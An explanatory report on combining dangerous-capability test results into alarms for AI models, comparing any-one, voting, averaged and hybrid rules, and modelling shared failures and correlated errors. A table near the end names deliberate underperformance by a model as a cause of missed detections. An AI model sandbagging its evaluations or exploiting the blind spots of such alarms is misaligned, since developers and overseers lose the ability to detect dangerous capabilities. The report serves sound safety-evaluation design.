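The weights differ whenever indicators differ in quality. Suppose a developer has one strong indicator, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and two weak ones, each with a 50% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate.

| Result | Sum of weights | Likelihood ratio | 2-of-3 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong indicator fires | 3.56 | 35 | No alarm |
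| Only the two weak indicators fire | −0.46 | 0.63 | Alarm |

A 2-of-3 vote gives no alarm when only the strong indicator fires, even though this result makes the capability much more likely than it was before the tests. The vote does give an alarm when only the two weak indicators fire. That result makes the capability slightly less likely, because the strong indicator would probably have fired if the capability were present.

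The optimal rule requires each detector's miss and false-alarm rates, which *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* describes as "not readily available in practice". Counting equal votes has the practical advantage of not requiring these individual rates, as *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) explains. But Abdelkader and colleagues point out that choosing the number of votes for a given overall false-alarm rate still requires statistical information or validation data.

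If one of the five tests does not run and the developer still requires two to fire, the probability of missing a broad capability rises from 3.1% to 8.4%.

The optimal rule also assumes independent errors, although *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated ones. It uses only yes-or-no results, so it ignores how far each score was from its threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues measured the resulting loss for four sensors, each with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

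| What each sensor reports | Combined false-alarm rate | Combined hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Yes or no, and whether the reading was close to the threshold | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| The reading itself | 0.1% | 99.98% |

One extra piece of information per sensor recovered most of the loss. This result applies to readings that follow a bell curve and a signal that reaches all four sensors equally, so it does not show that using the scores would help with a specialised capability.

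### How false alarms accumulate

All the rates so far are for one round of testing. If a developer tests a safe model at m checkpoints and the alarm has a false-alarm rate F at each, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − F)^m, assuming false alarms are independent across checkpoints. Monthly testing gives the following results over a year.

| Rule | False-alarm rate per checkpoint | Chance of at least one in 12 checkpoints | Average number in 12 checkpoints |
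|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 22.6% | 95% | 2.7 |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 24% | 0.27 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.01 |

A developer that uses the any-one rule every month should therefore expect two or three false alarms a year. If each one leads to two weeks of extra testing, that adds four to six weeks of work a year on a safe model.

Repeated tests also provide more chances to catch a dangerous model. The any-one rule takes an average of 1.3 checkpoints to catch the specialised capability, compared with 7.5 for the 2-of-5 rule, which still has an 18% chance of missing it after 12. These figures probably overstate the benefit of repetition, because the same errors can recur. A biology test with the wrong questions will have the same flaw at every checkpoint, and leaked questions will cause the same false alarm each time. Using new questions makes the checkpoints more independent.

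### What stricter thresholds cost

A designer who wants the any-one rule but not its 22.6% false-alarm rate can raise the individual thresholds. For an overall rate F with n independent indicators, each indicator needs a false-alarm rate of

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n).

With five indicators and a target of 5%, f is 1.02%. Dividing 5% by five gives 1%, which is nearly the same and keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the errors are not independent.

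The effect of a higher threshold on the hit rate depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for safe and dangerous models. For an indicator with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the averages of the two groups are then 2.17 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 1.02% reduces the hit rate from 70% to 44%.

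A fair comparison gives every rule the same overall false-alarm rate. The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules can use lower individual thresholds than the any-one rule, because a single false firing does not set them off. These are the results when each rule has an overall rate of 5%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each indicator | Hit rate of each indicator | Misses when all five detect it | Misses when only one does |
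|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1.0% | 44% | 5.5% | 54% |
| 2-of-5 | 7.6% | 77% | 1.1% | 78% |
| 3-of-5 | 18.9% | 90% | 0.8% | 85% |

When all three rules produce equally many false alarms, the best choice still depends on the capability. Voting is better at detecting a broad capability. The any-one rule is better at detecting a specialised one, but keeping its false alarms this low makes it miss more than half of the cases.

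A limit on false alarms over a whole year is stricter still. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 12 checkpoints at 5%, each of the five indicators needs a false-alarm rate of 0.085%. Each indicator's hit rate then falls to 17%, so the any-one rule misses the specialised capability 83% of the time at each checkpoint. Before accepting this miss rate, a designer should consider whether a less disruptive response to alarms would make a higher false-alarm rate tolerable, or whether a better test could separate safe and dangerous models more clearly.

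### When the alarm uses the highest danger level found

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far an AI system's capabilities may advance before repeated tests detect that it has crossed a danger threshold. The tests increase in severity, and the estimate of the system's danger is the highest level that any of them reveals. An alarm based on this estimate is an any-one rule, because a single positive test at or above the threshold sets it off.

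The model makes these assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and each test measures a level on it.
- At each level y, the tests have a sensitivity s(y), the rate at which they detect danger at that level. Negative results on tests of higher levels do not change this rate.
- A test for a level above the system's true danger always comes back negative, so there are no false positives.

If the threshold is y* and the true level has risen to y, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is

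1 − exp(−∫ s(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the true level. If the sensitivity is a constant s, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−s × (y − y*)). This is the continuous version of the any-one formula 1 − (1 − h)^n, with many tests that each have a small chance of detecting the danger.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5 and danger that rises by one unit per time step. The lag is the number of steps between the danger crossing the threshold and the crossing being detected. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce their results.

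| Sensitivity above the threshold | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag can be misleading on its own because it leaves out the crossings that the tests never detect. When the weaker tests become sparse above level 6, the share of undetected crossings rises from under 10% to 40%, and leaving them out lowers the average lag from 1.5 to 1.27 steps. A designer should report both the average lag and the share of undetected crossings.

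Where the tests lie on the scale also matters. If they are sparse between levels 5 and 6 but sensitive above 6, the average lag increases by about one step. If the threshold lies in the sparsely tested region, the chance of missing the crossing can exceed 80%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests of more severe levels. A developer that tests only around a distant threshold could fail to notice that its systems are approaching it.

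These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that real test results are hard to convert into sensitivities. They also acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. Without false positives, an extra test could never do harm, and there would be no reason to require more than one positive result.

Suppose instead that tests above the threshold give false positives at a rate of 0.05 per unit of danger. Over the five units from 5 to 10, the chance of a false alarm on a safe system is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%, close to the any-one rule's rate with five indicators. Each additional test raises that chance. The highest level found is also no longer a reliable lower bound on the danger, since one false positive on a severe test can make the estimate far too high. In the model, the estimate never falls as testing continues, so the error would remain until the system's true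 danger rose to the estimated level.

Requiring two positive tests above the threshold would reduce the false-alarm rate from 22% to 2.6%, if the tests err independently. But with a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of never detecting the crossing would rise from 8% to 29%. The single scale also doesn't distinguish between specialised capabilities, so a severe biology result and a severe hacking result would count as confirming each other. Bova and colleagues leave open how several measures of danger relate to each other.

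## Averaged scores and capabilities confined to one domain

An averaged-score rule uses the size of each score, so it is very good at detecting a capability that raises many indicators a little. But a capability that raises only one indicator may barely move the average.

### How an averaged-score alarm works

To put the scores on a common scale, the designer can test a group of models known to be safe, then express each new score as the number of standard deviations above the safe models' average on that test. The designer then averages the converted scores with equal weights and sets the alarm threshold high enough that few safe models reach it.

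Suppose safe models average 30 points, with a standard deviation of 10, on each of the five tests in the opening example. Measured in standard deviations from that average, the scores of 92, 35, 30, 28 and 25 are 6.2, 0.5, 0, −0.2 and −0.5, and their mean is 1.2. If the tests err independently and scores follow a bell curve, the mean of five scores has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, among safe models. A threshold of 1.645 × 0.45 = 0.74 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the alarm fires because 1.2 is above that threshold.

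On the original scale, that threshold is an average of 37.4 points. The rule in the opening example required 60 and missed the same model. Averages vary much less than single scores, so a designer who copies the threshold from the individual tests gets an alarm that almost never fires.

Even with the right threshold, the averaged rule misses less extreme cases. If the biology score were 65 instead of 92, the mean would be 0.66 and the alarm would not fire. An any-one rule with the same overall false-alarm rate would fire, because it requires only one score 2.32 standard deviations above the safe average, which is a score of about 53.

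### The case for averaging

Averaging reduces independent random errors because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. If each score has an error of about 10 points, the mean of 20 scores has an error of about 2.2. If a capability raises all 20 indicators by half a standard deviation, an averaged rule detects it 72% of the time, compared with 19% for the any-one rule, when both have a 5% false-alarm rate.

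No other rule can do better in that situation. Let z_i be the converted score on indicator i, and suppose the capability raises every indicator by the same amount δ. The scores are then

exp(δ × Σz_i − nδ²/2)

times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. This likelihood ratio depends on the scores only through their sum, so comparing the mean with a threshold uses all the relevant evidence. There is a similar result for p-values, where a p-value is the probability that a safe model would score at least as high. *TFisher Tests* (2018) cites proofs that multiplying the p-values together, a method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is asymptotically optimal when every test carries some signal.

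The average also does well against voting. The earlier comparison used five indicators and held every rule to a 5% false-alarm rate, and a capability raised the affected scores by 2.17 standard deviations. Adding the averaged rule to that comparison gives these results.

| Rule | Misses when all five detect it | Misses when only one does |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 5.5% | 54% |
| 2-of-5 | 1.1% | 78% |
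| 3-of-5 | 0.8% | 85% |
| Averaged score | 0.07% | 75% |

In both columns, the averaged rule misses fewer models than either vote. If the scores are reliable and comparable, averaging is therefore a better choice here than requiring several votes, but the any-one rule is clearly better than both for the specialised capability.

### How averaging dilutes a single high score

The sum of n independent converted scores has a standard deviation of √n among safe models. Dividing the sum by √n gives a standardised average, which has a standard deviation of 1 however many indicators there are. If a capability raises m of the indicators by δ, the sum rises by mδ, so the standardised average rises by

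mδ / √n.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645, and the hit rate is the probability that a standard normal variable is below mδ/√n − 1.645. With one affected indicator (m = 1), the score rises by only δ/√n. Increasing the number of indicators from 5 to 20 halves that rise, even though the dangerous model is the same.

Under the any-one rule, the threshold for each score must also rise as the designer adds indicators, but very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n) for n indicators.

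| Indicators (n) | Any-one threshold, in standard deviations | √(2 ln n) | Rise in one indicator that gives the average a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 3.03 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 3.72 | 52.0 |

The any-one rule has a hit rate of at least 50% when the rise equals its threshold, so the second and last columns are directly comparable. With 20 indicators, the averaged rule requires a rise more than two and a half times as large.

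Which rule is better depends on how many indicators are affected. These are the hit rates for 20 indicators when both rules have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| What the capability does | Any-one | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one indicator by 3 standard deviations | 60% | 17% |
| Raises five indicators by 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Raises all twenty by 1 | 52% | 99.8% |

In the first row, the affected indicator has a 58% chance of exceeding 2.80, and false firings on the other 19 raise the chance that at least one indicator fires to 60%. The standardised average rises by 3/√20, or 0.67, well short of the 1.645 threshold, compared with a rise of 4.47 in the last row.

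The number of affected indicators needed for averaging to beat the any-one rule depends on how much each one rises. If each rises by 1 standard deviation, averaging is better once two are affected. At 2 standard deviations it takes five, and at 3 it takes seven. Larger rises favor the any-one rule because a single affected indicator is then likely to cross its threshold.

These figures assume that a specialised model is ordinary in every other domain. A developer might instead have trained it heavily on biology, weakening its other skills. If one indicator rises by 3 and the other 19 fall by 0.2 each, the averaged rule detects the model 3.4% of the time. That is less than its 5% false-alarm rate, so the alarm is less likely to fire for this dangerous model than for a safe one. The any-one rule still detects the model 59% of the time, about as often as before.

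If the designer knew that exactly one indicator would rise, but not which, the best rule would use the likelihood ratio given by the average of exp(δz_i − δ²/2) over the indicators. With δ = 3, a score of 3 counts about 8,100 times as much as a score of 0 and 400 times as much as a score of 1. The highest score therefore dominates the average, and the rule behaves much like the any-one rule. A designer who can estimate how likely each kind of capability is could add the two likelihood ratios, weighted by those probabilities.

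### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians call a signal sparse if it affects few of the measured quantities and dense if it affects many. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how weak a sparse signal can be before no test can find it. Their model has n independent measurements, which all follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when there is no signal. A signal changes the mean to μ for a small fraction of them, and the tester doesn't know which ones.

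They write the affected fraction as n^(−β), so that about n^(1 − β) measurements are affected, and write μ as √(2r ln n). A larger β makes the signal sparser, and a larger r makes it stronger. As n grows, there is a sharp boundary for r above which a suitable test can detect the signal almost without error and below which no test can.

| Sparsity | Lowest r that any test can detect | Lowest r that the highest score can detect |
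|---|---|---|
| β between 1/2 and 3/4 | β − 1/2 | (1 − √(1 − β))² |
| β between 3/4 and 1 | (1 − √(1 − β))² | (1 − √(1 − β))² |

A test based on the highest score, which is the any-one rule with a common threshold, is therefore as good as any test when fewer than about n^(1/4) measurements are affected. Between n^(1/4) and √n, it does worse than the best test, though not always by much. With a million measurements and β = 0.6, about 250 are affected, and the formulas give a minimum μ of 1.66 for the best test and 1.93 for the highest score. Fisher's method of multiplying p-values fails throughout the sparse range.

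Donoho and Jin's alternative, called higher criticism, builds on an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's example, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Tukey proposed checking whether the number of significant results is surprisingly high. Higher criticism repeats this check at every significance level up to a limit, often 50%, and uses the most surprising result. In voting terms, it tries every value of k with a threshold suited to each. Donoho and Jin proved that it reaches the best possible boundary even when the number of affected measurements and the strength of the effect are unknown.

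Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, extended the theory to dense signals and to regression, testing whether any of p variables affects an outcome. Their main results require most pairs of variables to be only weakly correlated. For dense signals they used analysis of variance, which in the simplest case sums the squares of the measurements. If the variables that affect the outcome all have effects of equal size, the following tests are optimal or nearly optimal as p grows.

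| Variables that matter | With p = 10,000 | Tests that do as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| More than √p | Over 100 | Sum of squares |
| Between p^(1/4) and √p | 10 to 100 | Higher criticism |
| Fewer than p^(1/4) | Under 10 | Higher criticism and highest score |

The sum of squares and higher criticism together cover the whole range of sparsity, with stricter thresholds to account for running two tests. In simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 variables, the sum of squares outperformed the highest score when √p of the p variables mattered, and higher criticism performed competitively at every level of sparsity.

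The dense test in this theory sums the squares of the scores instead of averaging the scores, so it counts a fall as much as a rise, whereas only rises matter for a capability alarm. By an approximate calculation, it detects the three cases in the 20-indicator table 36%, 19% and 78% of the time. Dilution affects it less than it affects the plain average, but it is much weaker when every indicator rises together. So the theorems support the general contrast between sparse and dense signals, but not the exact crossover points for an average.

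The middle range, where the highest score falls short, also depends on assuming that all affected measurements rise equally. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, let the increases vary. If the increases follow a bell curve or a heavier-tailed distribution, some will be much larger than others, and the highest score then reaches the best possible boundary throughout the sparse range. Arias-Castro and colleagues had found the same for increases that follow a bell curve. Dangerous capabilities are unlikely to raise scores on different tests by the same amount, so this version of the model seems closer to the AI case.

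Li and Fithian warn that even very slight correlations between measurements can give higher criticism far more false alarms than intended, whereas the highest score is fairly robust to them. The threshold for higher criticism is also hard to calculate. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found that for 1,000 measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate, the asymptotic formula gives a threshold of 3.00, while simulation gives 4.77. They recommend simulation when the approximations are not accurate enough.

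A related test, the Berk–Jones statistic, can be more powerful than higher criticism. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, compared a modified version with higher criticism on 1,000 measurements at a 1% false-alarm rate. When, on average, 20 of the measurements rose by 2.5 standard deviations, the hit rates were 90% for modified Berk–Jones and 68% for higher criticism. When, on average, five rose by 4 standard deviations, the rates were nearly equal, at 87% and 89%.

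None of these theorems is a reliable guide for 20 indicators. The square root of 20 is 4.5 and its fourth root is 2.1, so the range in which higher criticism should beat the highest score covers about two to four indicators. Near the boundary, the theory may apply only to enormous samples. In one example Donoho and Jin calculated, the expected signal was smaller than the level higher criticism typically reaches by chance, even with ten billion measurements. For a set of AI tests, direct calculation or simulation with the actual number of indicators is more useful.

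The rules also differ in what reviewers learn from an alarm. When the any-one rule fires, reviewers can start with the domain whose score crossed its threshold. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that higher criticism can detect a signal even when the most extreme results mostly come from unaffected variables. Reviewers would then have good evidence that something had changed, but investigating the top-scoring domain would probably mislead them.

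### How the choice of scale changes the average

Even when all scores have equal weight, the scale of each score limits how far it can move the average. In the opening example, the four scores other than biology add up to 118, so even the maximum biology score of 100% would give an average of only 43.6. Reaching the threshold of 60 would take a biology score of 182, so the alarm could not go off however dangerous the model was in biology alone.

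Converting scores to standard deviations does not remove this limit. If safe models average 85% on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect score is only 3 standard deviations above their average. An alarm that averages 20 indicators and has a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a model with a perfect score on that test only about 16% of the time. A harder test, on which safe models score lower, would allow a dangerous model to score further above them.

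Scores that compare a model with people can have the opposite problem. Researchers who train AI systems to play Atari video games often use the human-normalised score, which *ANO* (2026) defines as

(model's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

A system that plays at random scores 0 and a typical human scores 1, with no upper limit. The table below uses random and human reference scores from *ANO* for three games and invented scores for the model.

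| Game | Random | Human | Model | Human-normalised | Capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator Action | 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Carnival | 380 | 4,000 | 2,190 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Air Raid | 400 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | | 3.67 | 0.67 |

The mean of 3.67 makes the model look far better than people, although in two of the three games it is only halfway from random play to the human level. The same problem arose in a real comparison in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced a widely used set of Atari tests. One learning method looked far better than the others on a baseline-normalised average entirely because of its result in the game Zaxxon.

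The size of a human-normalised score also depends on the gap between the human and random scores. Suppose random guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice biology test, untrained people get 30% and a model gets 90%. The model's normalised score is (90 − 25)/(30 − 25), or 13. If the people had scored 35%, it would be 6.5. Halving the score on one test in this way could move an average across several tests over its threshold or back under it. The same caution applies to averages over AI research tasks, such as the one Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

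Game researchers limit the influence of extreme results in several ways. *The Arcade Learning Environment* also gives the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes capping scores between 0 and 1, and notes that developers can get a high median by tuning a system for the games whose scores fall near the middle. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging, because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the mean.

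These methods work well for comparing general ability, where one exceptional result is a distraction, but they are a poor choice for an alarm that must catch specialised capabilities, because an exceptional result may be the only evidence of danger. In the Atari table, the median is 0.5 whether the model's normalised score in Elevator Action is 1 or 10.

The type of average also matters. A harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives most weight to the lowest scores. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a benchmark that uses a harmonic mean over 498 tasks in which AI systems try to make software faster. A single near-zero result carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score, compared with 0.2% if every task had counted equally. Penalising severe slowdowns can be reasonable in that benchmark,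 but in a capability alarm a harmonic mean would let one very low hacking score cancel a very high biology score.

### Adding an override for single scores

A designer who does not know how many indicators a capability will raise can combine an average with a single-score override. The alarm then fires if the average reaches its threshold or if any one score reaches a separate, higher threshold. Some hospital warning scores have such an override. In the opening example, an override at 90 would catch the biology score of 92 even if the average threshold stayed at 60.

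An override uses up part of the false-alarm allowance. Suppose the designer of the 20-indicator alarm allows 2.5% for the average and 2.5% for the override. The standardised threshold is then 1.96 for the average and 3.02 for each single score. Some safe models set off both parts, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 4.7% rather than 5%.

| What the capability does | Any-one | Average | Average with override |
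|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one indicator by 3 standard deviations | 60% | 17% | 54% |
| Raises five indicators by 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| Raises all twenty by 1 | 52% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The combined rule is never the best of the three, but it stays within about six percentage points of the best in every row. The override and the average need not have equal shares. Allowing 4% for the override and 1% for the average gives hit rates of at least 57% in the first row and 98% in the last, but only about 24% in the middle one. A designer who is mainly worried about specialised capabilities might accept this trade-off.

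Statistical research supports this general approach. In simulations, Li and Fithian found that combining the highest score with the sum of squares gave high power at every level of sparsity. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains that, in large problems, the highest score and the sum are often nearly independent, so each can add evidence that the other lacks. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) uses this independence to calculate the hit rate of a combined test. Its formula would give hit rates of 55% and 30% for the first two rows of the table, instead of 54% and 27%, because with only 20 indicators one high score still raises the average noticeably.

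Several of these papers merge the two p-values into one instead of giving each its own threshold. The Cauchy combination converts each p-value to cot(πp), which is very large when p is small, and averages the results. If the highest score has a p-value of 0.001 and the sum has a p-value of 0.6, the combined p-value is about 0.002, which is still strong evidence. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) uses this method to detect both sparse and dense changes when the number of affected measurements is unknown.

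However, the conversion gives a large negative number when p is close to 1. If the p-value for the sum were 0.999, it would cancel the 0.001 and the combined p-value would be 0.5. This could happen with a model that is dangerous in biology but unusually weak at everything else. *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving out p-values above a fixed cut-off. Two separate thresholds also avoid it and are easier to explain to the people who must act on the alarm.

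The override has the any-one rule's main weakness, because a single test with leaked questions can set it off. It can also miss a high score in one domain if that score is below its threshold. With the average threshold at 60 and the override at 90, a model that scores 85 in biology and about 30 elsewhere does not set off the alarm.

### Averaging only the highest scores

Another hybrid averages only the highest few scores, so that irrelevant low scores can't dilute a high one. In the opening example, the mean of the top two scores is 63.5, compared with 42 for all five. If one of 20 indicators rises by 6 standard deviations, which is a very large change, the mean of all 20 rises by 0.3 and the mean of the top three by about 1.6.

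Part of that gain disappears once the designer sets the threshold correctly. Even for a safe model, the highest three of 20 scores are on average 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, and their mean varies more between safe models than the mean of all 20 does, so the threshold has to be higher. One very large error can also still set off the alarm, which a rule requiring two votes would prevent.

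The best number of scores to include depends on how many the capability raises. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) compares methods on ten tests. A method that uses the three strongest results does extremely well when three tests carry a signal and the rest show unusually weak results. When all ten carry a signal, it does worse than Fisher's method, which uses all the results. *Detecting weak signals by combining small P-values in genetic association studies* (2018) describes versions that try including different numbers of results and choose the best, but the threshold must then account for that choice.

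A designer can also include only the scores above a cut-off, however many there are. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) describes this approach for monitoring many data streams when the number of affected streams is unknown, which makes both the highest value and the sum unreliable. Scores below the cut-off contribute nothing, so they can't dilute or cancel a high score. But if all the indicators rise slightly, most may stay below the cut-off and be ignored, whereas an ordinary average would include them.

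If the designer knows which indicators belong together, it is better to use that knowledge than to rely on the scores alone. Suppose the 20 indicators consist of four tests in each of five domains. The alarm could average the four tests within each domain, then apply the any-one rule to the five averages. The hit rates below are for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What the capability does | Any-one over 20 tests | Average of 20 tests | Any-one over five domain averages |
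|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four tests in one domain by 1 standard deviation | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| Raises one test by 3 | 60% | 17% | 24% |

Grouping tests by domain works well when a capability raises the score on every test in its domain, because averaging reduces noise without mixing in unrelated scores. If only one of the four tests can detect the capability, the other three dilute its effect on the average just as unrelated domains would. "Biology" may therefore be too broad a group if one test measures knowledge of viruses and another measures skill at planning laboratory work.

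## Indicators that fail together or stop responding

The error rates so far mostly assume that indicators err independently. Tests of one AI model usually share software, staff and settings, so a single mistake can make several scores wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Voting can correct an error only if the error makes the indicators disagree. If a fault lowers all five scores, the indicators still agree, which looks like strong evidence of safety.

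### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 to allow for such failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits the failure rate λ of a component into an independent part and a shared part,

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where β is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel in the group.

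The same idea works for the probability that an AI indicator misses a capability. If each indicator has a miss rate m, a shared cause makes all of them miss with probability βm. Otherwise each one misses independently with probability

q = (1 − β)m / (1 − βm),

which keeps its overall miss rate at m. The any-one rule then misses with probability

βm + (1 − βm) × q^n.

With five indicators, a miss rate of 30% and a β of 10%, the first term is 3% and the second is 0.16%. The rule therefore misses 3.2% of the time, about 13 times the 0.24% expected if the indicators failed independently. Adding indicators hardly helps because the first term does not depend on n, so the rule would still miss 3.0% of the time with 20 indicators.

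The formula for false alarms has the same form. If f is the false-alarm rate of each indicator and β_f the fraction of false firings with a shared cause, the k-of-n rule gives a false alarm with probability

β_f × f + (1 − β_f × f) × P(at least k of n fire independently),

where each indicator fires independently with probability (1 − β_f)f / (1 − β_f × f). The table uses the earlier rates of 30% and 5%, with 10% for both values of β.

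| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with β = 10% | False alarms if independent | False alarms with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 0.24% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 21.1% |
| 2-of-5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3-of-5 | 16.3% | 16.2% | 0.12% | 0.59% |

When indicators fail together, the any-one rule loses most of its protection against misses, which had looked like its main strength. The 3-of-5 rule had looked strongest at avoiding false alarms, but it now has five times as many. The any-one rule's false alarms fall slightly because several false firings on the same model count as one alarm.

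For a broad capability, this changes when the any-one rule is the better choice. It previously had a lower expected loss than 2-of-5 once a miss was about 711 times as bad as a false alarm. With these values of β, a miss has to be more than about 880 times as bad. A specialised capability is different because only one indicator could detect it, so there was no redundancy to lose.

In plant shutdown systems, the shared term can outweigh the effect of voting. In the earlier sensor example, a 1oo2 pair failed to act on 0.14% of occasions and a 2oo3 group on 0.43%. Rausand and Lundteigen's formulas add the same shared term to both, which raises these figures to 0.45% and 0.68% when β is 10%. The group then fails about one and a half times as often as the pair, instead of three times as often.

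Lundteigen and Rausand give the matching formula for spurious trips. For k of at least 2, a koon group trips at a rate of about

n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × [(1 − β_S)λ_S]^k × R^(k − 1) + β_S × λ_S,

where λ_S is the rate at which one channel fires wrongly, β_S the shared fraction of those firings and R the average repair time. The last term is again the same for every k. Under independence, the 2oo3 group tripped about 500 times less often than one sensor. If β_S is 10%, it can't do better than ten times less often.

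Misses and false alarms need separate values of β because their causes can differ. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can stop a shutdown valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. Similarly, a time limit that is too short for a whole set of AI tests can cause shared misses but not shared false alarms, while leaked questions can cause shared false alarms but not shared misses.

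Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in the safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors. Experience suggests that this range can be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11% to 20% for the main equipment groups, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. For pressure, temperature, level and flow sensors, they suggest 15%. The rates varied widely between installations, and some installations had no shared-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

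A designer of an AI alarm has no comparable maintenance records and so should try several values of β. In the five-indicator example, the any-one rule misses 1.7% of the time when β is 5% and 6.1% when β is 20%.

### Averages of correlated scores

Averaging relies on errors in opposite directions offsetting each other, which happens less when errors are correlated. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one indicator. Independent indicators would reduce it to 1/n, so the correlated set is worth only

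n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent indicators. This is the effective number of indicators.

| Correlation ρ | 5 indicators count as | 20 indicators count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

In the earlier example with 20 independent indicators, the averaged rule had a 72% chance of detecting a capability that raised all of them by half a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5 between indicators, that chance falls to 17% if the designer raises the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. A designer who keeps the old threshold gets false alarms on 31% of safe models.

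The scores of safe models determine where the threshold must be, so the correlation among safe models is the relevant one here. This correlation reflects both shared errors in the tests and harmless differences in general ability.

### Shared causes in AI tests

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to that cause. Their examples include the same software, staff and procedures, and AI tests often share all three.

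| Shared cause | Effect on scores | Main error | Way to weaken the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Lowers them | Miss | Larger budgets and several test set-ups |
| Faulty common software or grader | Either | Either | A second set-up or grader |
| Leaked test items | Raises them | False alarm | New, unpublished items |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers them | Miss | Evidence from the model's internal activity |

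Weak elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. One cause is allowing too little computation during a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard tests) covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, which was roughly ten to a thousand times the usual allowance on the five benchmarks outside hacking. Models could also summarise earlier work to make room for more, and submit answers more than once.

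Larger budgets substantially improved scores in hacking, mathematics, expert knowledge and tasks at a computer terminal. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget may understate capability more with each generation. A developer that sets one low budget for its whole test set could get several misses from that one decision. Gains on some of the other benchmarks were weaker, so a low budget would not affect every indicator equally, although the beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure does.

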